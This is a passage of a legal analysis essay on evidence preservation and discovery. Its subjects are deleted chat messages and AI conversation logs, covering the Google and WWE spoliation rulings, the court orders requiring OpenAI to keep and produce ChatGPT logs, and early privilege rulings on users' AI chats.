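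Google's system was fragile because each employee had to make a legal judgment about each conversation within a day, and no one checked. An employee who forgot could not fix the mistake later. Later evidence suggests that few people remembered. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* summarizes an expert report that Texas and other states filed in January 2025 in a case about Google's advertising technology. The expert calculated that Google had failed to preserve 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%, and found nobody in the data who had personally switched history on. Those are one side's figures from a limited set of logs. Even so, it is hard to defend a preservation system as a reasonable step when no one in the sample used it.

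Two other federal judges criticized Google for similar conduct without sanctioning it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolized internet search. According to Herrold and Jacobs, he did not sanction the company because there was enough evidence of a violation without the chats and the claims did not depend on Google's intent. He warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own risk". Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google in the federal government's advertising case in April 2025, wrote that its "systematic disregard" of the rules on spoliation "may well be sanctionable". She too found the company liable without relying on an adverse inference.

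The three judges differed less about Google's conduct than about whether a sanction would change the result. Donato had a jury to instruct. Mehta and Brinkema were deciding the cases themselves, and a presumption against Google would have added little once they had decided that it had broken the law. This approach makes sense in each case, but it is a weak deterrent. A company that deletes its chats may face no extra penalty if it loses anyway, and if it wins because the chats are gone, the judge may never learn what they contained. Edelman's conclusion that Google has faced no real penalty seems too strong given Donato's instruction to the jury, but the fees Donato awarded were trivial for a company of Google's size.

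In January 2024, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded to practices like these by rewriting the standard letters and demands they send to companies, including grand jury subpoenas and requests for documents about proposed mergers. The new wording explicitly covers collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging, which deletes content automatically after a short time. In the announcement, the agencies gave Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples and warned that failure to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

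The agencies say their requests had always covered these messages. The new wording matters mainly as proof that recipients were told, so that, as one official put it, neither lawyers nor their clients "can feign ignorance". The Justice Department has since archived the announcement, with a general warning that archived material may be outdated. This doesn't reduce anyone's duty to preserve messages, which rests on court decisions and the demands a company actually receives.

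### Signal messages in a wrestling merger

A Delaware case from 2026 shows how much harder a court can be on people who change deletion settings themselves. Shareholders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) alleged that its controlling stockholder, Vince McMahon, steered the company into a merger with Endeavor, the owner of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. McMahon's old friend Ari Emanuel ran Endeavor, and the shareholders said McMahon wanted a continuing job and help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct.

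WWE sent McMahon and other executives a legal hold about the misconduct allegations on June 21, 2022. The hold made them responsible for saving any relevant text messages that would otherwise delete automatically. Several of them then shortened the deletion times on their Signal chats. On August 5, the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information, its president, Nick Khan, set a chat with McMahon to delete after one hour. On January 13, 2023, the day McMahon signed a settlement over misconduct claims, he set two chats to delete after one day. On Signal, any participant can change the setting for everyone in a chat, so one person can erase another's copy.

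The Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Laster, 2026) found that the executives had been at least reckless. They claimed to know little about Signal's settings, but they had changed them repeatedly. Khan testified that he had "no idea" why he had written "Langis", which is Signal spelled backwards.

The executives argued that the June notice concerned misconduct, not a merger, and that their duty to keep messages about the sale began only with a second notice in January 2023. Laster disagreed on both points. Emanuel's voicemails had tied the deal to the investigation, so the same message could concern both subjects. Because big mergers often lead to litigation, sophisticated people should have expected a lawsuit by August 31, 2022, almost five months before the second notice and more than a year before anyone sued over the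 merger.

Laster also explained how to judge prejudice when no one can read the missing messages. The side asking for sanctions must give a plausible reason they could have been relevant. The side that lost them must then show that the loss did no harm. The defendants pointed out that TKO (the merged company) and Endeavor had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody could know how many messages were missing, and that people who delete selectively have probably deleted the most revealing ones. This answers Google's no-prejudice argument better than anything in Mehta's ruling, because even a large number of carefully written documents is weak evidence of what people wrote where they expected no record.

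The court presumed five facts against McMahon and Khan, including that McMahon had decided on a deal with Endeavor before WWE's board began looking at alternatives. The defendants could still disprove these facts at trial, but only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Reach Deal With Investors to End UFC Merger Suit* (2026) reported a settlement on June 7, twelve days after the ruling and one day before the trial was due to start. The shareholders' law firm, Bernstein Litowitz (2026), put the amount at $147.5 million. The sanctions must have increased the pressure to settle, but the shareholders also had Emanuel's voicemails as evidence.

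A federal judge might not have gone as far. Delaware's version of Rule 37(e) allows severe sanctions for recklessness, while the federal rule requires intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. Laster therefore did not need to decide whether the executives meant to destroy evidence. A federal judge would have had to find that they did before presuming facts against them, although the dates on which they changed the settings would have been good evidence of intent.

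### The case for letting messages disappear

Companies that delete messages quickly can correctly argue that deletion is lawful before a duty to preserve arises. Donato did not sanction Google for having a 24-hour default, and the company could have kept it for employees whose work had no connection to a dispute. But a 2008 memo makes this argument harder for Google. In it, the company's general counsel, Kent Walker, mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters", asked employees to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and announced shorter retention for chats. Government lawyers treat the memo as early evidence of intent. It is ambiguous on its own, because companies may lawfully tell their staff to write less. But if a company adopts a deletion policy because of particular cases it already expects, it can't claim that it was free to delete material relevant to those cases.

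Broker-dealers must keep business communications whether or not anyone is likely to sue, so their regulator need not prove prejudice or intent. Ramsden and Loring note that 12 firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of $63.1 million, in penalties announced in January 2025, because their staff had used "off-channel" communications, meaning business messages sent outside the firms' recordkeeping systems. These cases did not involve AI, but a broker who moves work from email to an unapproved chatbot could create a similar gap in the firm's records.

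Cost is a better argument against disclosing messages than against saving them. According to estimates in the Texas filings, the employees involved sent and received 2.8 to 4 million chat messages a year. That is a lot for lawyers to read but not much for Google to store. The federal rules address the expense of reading by limiting discovery to what is proportional to the needs of a case. A company can therefore save a large set of messages and later persuade a judge that no one should have to review them all.

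Deleting messages also limits what a thief can steal, and the judges' findings don't contradict this. But a legal hold need only cover certain people and subjects for as long as the dispute lasts. In the Google and WWE cases, the companies had already sent notices to those people, so turning off deletion for them would have exposed few other people's messages to theft.

The hardest argument to dismiss is that people need somewhere to talk informally and be wrong. The government's brief against Google described chats as one of the only places where employees were free to write down candid opinions, which is why the plaintiffs wanted them. Saving everything doesn't guarantee candid records either, since Mehta observed that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. The law compromises by requiring people to preserve written messages only once a dispute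 is expected, and a hold doesn't generally require anyone to record a conversation in a corridor. This leaves most employees plenty of room for informal talk most of the time, but it leaves very little for executives who negotiate a contested merger by text message, and the Delaware ruling suggests that they shouldn't have more.

### Legal holds on employees' AI conversations

Courts have not created a separate preservation rule for AI. Kilpatrick advises that a hold notice should name the AI tools and cover prompts, outputs, their logs and metadata, and any documents that summarize or evaluate AI use. The notice does not have to cover every conversation in the company. K&L Gates says that preserving all AI data is rarely reasonable or proportional, and recommends finding out which of the relevant people used AI, what they used it for, and where the results are.

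An instruction not to delete anything may fail even if every employee obeys it. National Law Review's *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) explains that some tools delete data quickly, overwrite it as users revise their requests, or keep it only in audit logs that an administrator has to configure. Employees may also use tools that neither the IT department nor the lawyers know about. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* notes that the duty to preserve evidence still applies to such data if it is relevant and within the organization's control. A company may struggle to show what it controls in an employee's personal account, so it should ask about these accounts early.

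For the dehumidifier company, the steps would depend on how the manager had reached the assistant.

| How she used the assistant | How the text could disappear | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Through the employer's business account | The employer's own retention setting deletes it | Suspend deletion for her account and check separately stored items such as Copilot's memories |
| Through a tool the employer built on a provider's API | The employer's log storage deletes it on a schedule few people know | Confirm the actual period and copy the logs before it ends |
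| Through her personal account | She deletes it, or a temporary chat expires | Ask her at once to export the conversation and stop using temporary chats for related work |
| Through a service with zero data retention | The provider stores nothing after answering | Look for copies on the company's side and consider turning on logging for future use |

### Three cases about missing AI logs

The New York Times made a mistake of the kind described in the table's second row. For its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, its lawyers ordered a hold on the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool it had built for staff to use OpenAI's models. According to the newspaper, the employee responsible for the hold believed the logs were already being kept for a year, but the system deleted them after 90 days. The Times lost about five months of prompts and outputs, from November 2023 to March 2024. After finding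 the error, it moved the logs to storage with a 360-day retention period and saved a second copy on a system that keeps data for ten years.

OpenAI wanted to question a Times representative about the lost logs, and both OpenAI and Microsoft wanted all the surviving ones. Wang (2025), the magistrate judge who had also issued the preservation order against OpenAI, refused both requests in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Wang reasoned that the case was about OpenAI's use of the newspaper's articles, not how the newspaper's staff used OpenAI's products. Since the logs were not relevant, their "inadvertent loss" did not raise an issue under Rule 37(e).

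The order also included an estimate of the cost of reviewing AI logs. The Times had more than 80,000 entries, which its lawyers would have needed to check for confidential legal advice and journalists' sources. At one minute each, that would take about 1,333 hours. Two lawyers working 60 hours a week and each charging $750 an hour would need 11 weeks and cost about $1 million. Wang concluded that producing the logs would have been disproportionate even if they had been relevant.

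This should give employers little comfort. Wang never decided whether the Times had taken reasonable steps, because the answer made no difference. In the dehumidifier case, the prompt bears directly on what the company knew, and a judge would have to ask why nobody had checked the deletion setting. An honest mistake would probably not amount to intent to deprive, but it could still justify measures to cure the prejudice.

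The timing of deletion was the issue in a dispute over Unknown Worlds Entertainment, a video game studio that Krafton had bought. Krafton had agreed to pay the sellers an earnout, an extra sum that depended on the studio's results. Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* describes how Krafton's chief executive followed a chatbot's suggestions and set up "Project X" to renegotiate the earnout or take full control of the studio. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) was able to quote the chatbot's advice at some length because outputs had survived in Slack.

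Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted ChatGPT logs. The company maintained that he did so before it anticipated litigation. *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026) reports that the motion over the deletions ended without a published ruling on whether the other side could have obtained the original queries. Krafton made a similar accusation in return. On the day it fired three of the studio's leaders, one of them suggested in a group chat that the others check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything "incriminating".

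*From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) discusses the Krafton and WWE cases together as guidance for directors. If Laster's reasoning about mergers also holds for earnouts, an executive who is planning how to avoid a large payment should expect the sellers to sue, and should stop deleting messages well before the sellers' lawyers write. The chatbot's advice to Krafton's chief executive included a plan for a legal fight, and having such a plan would make it harder for anyone to claim they hadn't expected one.

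In a third case, *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a solo practitioner in Alabama named Gregory Harp had used generative AI to make false statements to a federal court. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that he then deleted his ChatGPT account to destroy the evidence. The judge publicly reprimanded him, removed him from the case and suspended him from practice for six months. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit then opened its own disciplinary proceedings (*In re*, 2026). The case shows that a judge will treat deleting an AI account like shredding a file when the motive is clear, but it is a poor guide to what an employer would face, because Harp was a lawyer answering to the court for his own conduct.

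### Where the comparison with colleagues' messages fails

Treating AI logs like any other electronic evidence works well for deciding when the duty to preserve begins, but less well for judging how much harm a loss does. If a manager texts a colleague, the colleague may have a copy and can testify about what the message said, but if she types the same thing to an AI assistant, she is usually the only human witness. The provider may keep a copy for a few weeks, but if that expires, nobody can recover the answer by asking again, because the model may have changed and can give different answers to the same prompt. Lost AI conversations will therefore often be harder to replace than lost messages, which makes prejudice easier to show.

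Intent will often be harder to show with AI tools. The WWE executives set the deletion time for each chat by hand. An AI tool's deletion period may be a vendor default that the user has never seen, or a storage setting that an engineer chose for unrelated reasons. Losses like the one at the Times will probably be common, and the federal rule allows at most curative measures for them. A Delaware court could also ask whether someone knew of the risk and ignored it.

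The comparison is weakest where a system never saved the conversation. A Signal message stays on someone's phone until the timer runs out, and stopping the timer preserves it. Under zero data retention, there may be no saved copy to preserve. The *National Law Review* article advises companies to turn on logging "where needed", but Rule 37(e) penalizes the loss of information, and a duty to preserve does not obviously include a duty to start recording. Much should depend on when and why someone chose not to save the conversations. A hospital that adopted zero retention years before a dispute, to protect its patients, has a good justification. An employee who switches to temporary chats the week after receiving a hold notice is doing much the same as the executives who shortened their Signal timers.

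## The court orders to keep and hand over ChatGPT conversations

The copyright litigation in which the New York Times lost some of its own AI logs also led to a much larger dispute over OpenAI's logs. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles for users. In April 2025, a dozen similar suits by publishers and authors were consolidated before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handling evidence disputes. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which allows some copying without a license and depends partly on whether the copy competes with the original. Both sides therefore had reasons to study what ordinary users type into ChatGPT.

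### Keeping chats that users had deleted

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs that might show copying. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had not said whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily, so Wang's *Order* of May 13, 2025 directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied to future deletions, including those users requested or privacy laws might require.

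The order did not explicitly exempt any users. According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025), it covered temporary chats and responses sent through the API. In practice, it did not cover some business customers. OpenAI maintained that it did not control the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations. For customers with zero data retention, there should have been no stored logs to save.

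OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. Wang responded in a second *Order* on May 16 with a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete chats more often than others, the surviving logs will understate the copying. Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

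That inference is weak evidence, since people have many innocent reasons to delete a chat about a divorce or an illness. But deletion is permanent, and a judge who waits for proof may have no deleted chats left to test. Wang invited both sides to propose a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from the rest. At a hearing on May 27, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. The order was reasonable as a stopgap, but it is harder to justify for the four and a half months it lasted, because a modest sample of deleted chats could probably have answered the question sooner.

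OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to keep preserving data from selected accounts, which Willison (2025) describes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* as accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American deleted in July 2025.

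### How large a sample to take

OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage. In its first objection to handing over the logs, OpenAI (2025) explained that it can search them only by limited metadata, such as the date, until it decompresses them. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

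The size of the sample mattered because the publishers expected relevant chats to be rare. When they asked for 120 million conversations, they estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% would involve their content. The last column below shows how many relevant conversations each proposal would contain at those rates.

| Date in 2025 | Proposal | Conversations | Number likely to involve the publishers' content |
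|---|---|---|---|
| May | Publishers' first proposal | 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 |
| June | OpenAI's offer | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |
| July | Publishers' request to the court | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |

At the lower rate, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 relevant conversations, with a 95% margin of error of about 28, or 14%. With 120 million, the margin would shrink to about 6%. The smaller sample is large enough to estimate an overall rate but not to compare newspapers or months. The publishers accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more. In August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata.

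Accounts of the case disagree about how many logs the 20 million chats were drawn from. Growthyweb's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Share 20 Million Anonymized ChatGPT Chats* (2026) gives the sample as roughly 0.5% of all preserved logs, which implies a total of about 4 billion. But OpenAI told Wang in May 2025 that it was preserving "tens of billions of conversations", and Wang used the same range in December. The higher total is more reliable, and it makes the sample at most 0.2% of the logs. The difference hardly affects the statistics, because when a random sample is a small share of the total, its precision depends on the sample's size rather than the total's.

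In October the publishers accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement to give them all 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it had agreed only to create a sample that could be searched for relevant chats. It proposed searching for keywords and for n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words that a chat shares with an article, and handing over the matches. For the remaining conversations it would use classifiers, programs that sort chats by topic, so that both sides could count the uses of ChatGPT without reading the text.

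### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 required OpenAI to produce the entire sample, whether or not it had earlier agreed to. On December 3, she refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons concerning relevance and proportionality.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. Wang replied that those conversations were relevant to OpenAI's own fair use defense, since they showed what else people do with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that she also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated evidence. Ordinary users' chats could show whether ChatGPT reproduces articles in normal use.

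OpenAI later used the sample in this way. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in its October 2026 brief that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. That is far below the publishers' estimate, though a verbatim copy is a narrower category than a chat involving their content. To argue that 24 is a small number, OpenAI has to rely on the millions of other chats it had called irrelevant. Wang was therefore right that those chats mattered, but OpenAI could have made the same argument from a count of them, without anyone reading their text.

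Proportionality requires a judge to weigh the usefulness of the evidence against the burden of producing it, including the loss of privacy. Wang accepted that the users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting the use of evidence in the case. The reduction protects only the people whose chats are not in the sample. Wang also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic in which a court had ordered the company to produce a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, which makes the case a weak guide to what a court should compel.

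Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He was checking only for clear errors or mistakes of law, so his ruling doesn't mean he would have struck the same balance.

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to relevant ones. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein considered the privacy interests in that case much stronger because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The court in *Heppner* later relied on that reasoning about voluntary disclosure in a dispute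 over a user's own AI chats. Stein also found no precedent requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

Another precedent, *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), was closer to OpenAI's position. A judge in the same court limited the production of chats from a weight-loss service to those that matched search terms, because the others contained "highly personal, irrelevant information". Wang said that case was different because every log in the ChatGPT sample had some relevance. This reasoning could justify very broad disclosure, since almost any conversation shows something about how people use a chatbot. A company that defends its product by pointing to its many harmless uses may make those users' conversations subject to disclosure.

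The publishers' best argument against the search proposal is that OpenAI would have controlled a search for evidence that could make it lose the case. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that when one party controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. Matching runs of words would also miss close paraphrases, which might serve a reader as well as the original article. These are good reasons to let the publishers test the search, but they do not by themselves show that the publishers needed to hold the text of every unrelated chat.

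### What is left after names are removed

OpenAI used software to strip names, contact details and numeric identifiers from the sample. In its December brief, OpenAI (2025) stressed that this software was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, personal finances, source code or trading strategies.

Suppose the sample included the dehumidifier manager's chat. The software would remove her name, her email address and her customers' phone numbers. It might leave the three complaints, the test results and her question about telling the government. A stranger could not identify her from these, but a colleague or a lawyer suing over the same defect might recognize the episode at once. Removing names from free text protects the writer much less from people who know part of the story than from strangers.

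OpenAI's brief cites a well-known failure of this kind. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. AOL had labeled each person's searches with a single number, so readers could piece them together. A sample that includes at most one conversation in 500 gives a reader less to combine, although one long chat can reveal as much as weeks of searches. The AOL case shows that a reader can identify someone from text that doesn't include their name, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with ChatGPT logs.

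Heavier redaction can also remove useful evidence. OpenAI added extra layers to its AI redaction tool, and the sample it delivered on December 15, 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering facts. In a later motion, the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), said that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses. Such mistakes are hard for a filter to avoid because it would have to work out why each name appears in a conversation. A reporter's name in a copied article is evidence of where the text came from, while the same name in someone's account of a divorce is private.

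Since so much private text remains, the protective order is probably the most important safeguard. The logs go to the lawyers and experts working for the publishers and, under a further ruling in December 2025, to those working for a class of authors. The public and the newspapers' newsrooms do not have general access. But the court in *Rajaratnam* pointed out that a protective order does not prevent the initial disclosure to the other side. It can stop an expert from publishing what someone wrote about a miscarriage, but not from reading it.

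### Another 88 million logs and a request for sanctions

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as anonymous and recently discovered, and report that Wang left the privacy safeguards to be settled in a confidential meeting. With the original sample, the orders now cover up to 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the publishers had sought. The total may be smaller, because OpenAI says the extra logs came from the same pool and some could be duplicates.

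The publishers say that these logs came from two datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which OpenAI had assembled for an internal project called Giraffe. They say OpenAI had the larger one, already stripped of identifying details, by June 2023. If that is right, OpenAI had a large collection of searchable chats while it was telling the court that its logs would be hard to search. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the larger dataset had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025.

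On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search and of deleting billions of conversations, some after the May 2025 order. They also say it replaced more than a million conversations in the chosen sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion puts these replacements at 10% of the sample, although its figures come to closer to 9%. The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. They also want the jury to be told this, and they want their legal costs.

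These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted in the public version of the motion. The motion's account of the lost evidence also mixes deletion with compression, even though OpenAI decompressed stored logs to create the sample. For deletions between January and May 2025, OpenAI can point out that Wang had declined to order wholesale preservation, but deletions after May 13 are harder to excuse. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still "an ongoing issue" about whether and how OpenAI had complied.

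OpenAI responded in August that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions, and no ruling on the July motion had been reported by early December 2026. Under Rule 37(e), the harshest penalties for lost data would require proof of intent. The parties have also asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial.

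### People outside the lawsuit

The central objection to these orders is that they affect millions of people who have no part in the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody notified the users or gave them a say. The article treats 20 million chats as 20 million people, which probably overstates the number, since one person can have several chats in the sample. The complaint is otherwise fair, because someone who does not know that their chat is in the sample cannot tell a judge that it contains legal advice or a confidential source.

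OpenAI argued on the users' behalf, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the publishers, who called its privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Those reasons don't make its privacy argument wrong, but they leave users depending on a representative whose interests may change. An appeals court said in 1987, in a case named for the Times, that the job of protecting absent people "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge".

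The treatment of the Times's own logs shows the advantage of being a party to the lawsuit. Wang did not make the newspaper produce them, because they were irrelevant and its lawyers would have had to check each one for confidential material. No one checked the ChatGPT users' conversations this way. At her estimate of a minute each, checking 20 million of them would take about 333,000 hours, or 160 years of full-time work for one person. The users' chats are more relevant, since the lawsuit concerns what OpenAI's product does. But they could contain the same kinds of secrets, and software that removes names is a poor substitute for a lawyer looking for privileged advice.

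The objection is strongest for people who had deleted their chats. They had chosen not to leave a record, and OpenAI had told them their chats would normally be gone within 30 days. The company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized the order in public posts in June 2025, but a user who missed them could easily have kept using temporary chats in the belief that they would be deleted. A clear notice on the screen where people type would have let them take the order into account when deciding what to write.

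Still, keeping those chats did not mean handing them to the publishers. Wang described the 20 million as "retained" logs, and the publishers complain that OpenAI replaced selected chats after they were deleted. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that in January the publishers were also demanding access to deleted chats. If they pursue that demand, Stein's January 5 reasoning will not be enough to support it, because he relied partly on OpenAI keeping users' conversations in the normal course of its business. OpenAI kept the deleted chats only because a court ordered it to.

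## Whether a user's own AI conversations can be kept out of court

The ChatGPT users whose conversations went to the publishers' lawyers had no part in that lawsuit. When people face a lawsuit or a criminal charge themselves, the other side may ask for their own chats. American law offers two main grounds for refusing. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, such as notes on the weak points of a case, though a judge can sometimes order its release if the other side shows a substantial need. In February 2026 two federal courts applied these rules to AI conversations for the first time and reached opposite results.

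### The 31 documents in *Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a Texas executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to write reports on what the government might charge and how he could respond. FBI agents arrested him that November, searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

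In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) set out three elements of attorney-client privilege: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these.

The first element was missing because Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing a prompt is more like writing in an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

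The claim of confidentiality failed largely because of Anthropic's privacy policy. Rakoff read the February 2025 version as notifying users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited the ruling that upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs. Dunning, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that the court did not address whether Heppner had opted out of training or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats. Those facts seem important because a company that reserves the right to disclose a conversation may never do so.

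Rakoff called the third element a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude says it does not give any. When prosecutors asked, Claude answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion, because a disclaimer is little evidence of why someone typed a question, and Heppner had plainly been looking for legal analysis.

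Sending the documents to Heppner's lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. The court added in a footnote that if he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot to get a plainer explanation could lose the privilege for that email.

The work-product claim failed on narrower grounds. Under Second Circuit precedent, which binds federal courts in New York, the doctrine shelters lawyers' thinking by protecting material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Heppner also invoked a criminal rule that lets defendants withhold their own papers from pretrial discovery, but Rakoff found that it did not apply because agents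 had seized these papers under a warrant.

The opinion leaves open what would have happened if a lawyer had directed the work. In that case, the court wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like an accountant or other trained professional who assists a lawyer and whose exchanges with the client can be privileged. But lawyers should be careful about relying on that sentence, because Anthropic's privacy policy would have been the same whoever told Heppner to use Claude, so the confidentiality problem would have remained. Dunning and colleagues expect courts to treat a closed business system differently, although neither of the February rulings involved one.

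Because Heppner lost the claim, prosecutors could read the documents, but Law360's *USA v. Heppner* reports that Rakoff suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic. A jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other charges on May 7, 2026, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025).

### A plaintiff without a lawyer

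On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled for an AI user in a civil case. Sohyon Warner had sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she started the case with a lawyer but was representing herself by the time Gilbarco demanded all documents about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

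Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused the demand. The federal civil rules protect material that a party prepares for litigation, so Warner could claim work-product protection without a lawyer. Gilbarco argued that she had waived it by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a party waives this protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if human administrators work behind the scenes. He agreed with Warner that accepting Gilbarco's theory would remove the protection from work drafted in almost any modern software.

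The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. Patti also rejected the demand because Gilbarco filed its motion 18 days after discovery closed, and because the material was irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing it. He did not analyze whether attorney-client privilege covered the chats. His sense of fairness is persuasive, though. He also refused Warner's request for two internal investigation reports that Gilbarco was withholding as privileged, so that each side kept its own thinking private.

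### Why the results differ

Differences in law and facts explain much of the split. A client who shares a privileged communication with an outsider generally loses the privilege, whereas work product normally stays protected unless it is likely to reach an opponent. Patti could therefore have accepted everything Rakoff wrote about Anthropic's privacy policy and still ruled for Warner. Warner was also representing herself in a civil case, under a rule that explicitly covers a party's work. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, and faced criminal charges in a circuit with a narrower rule.

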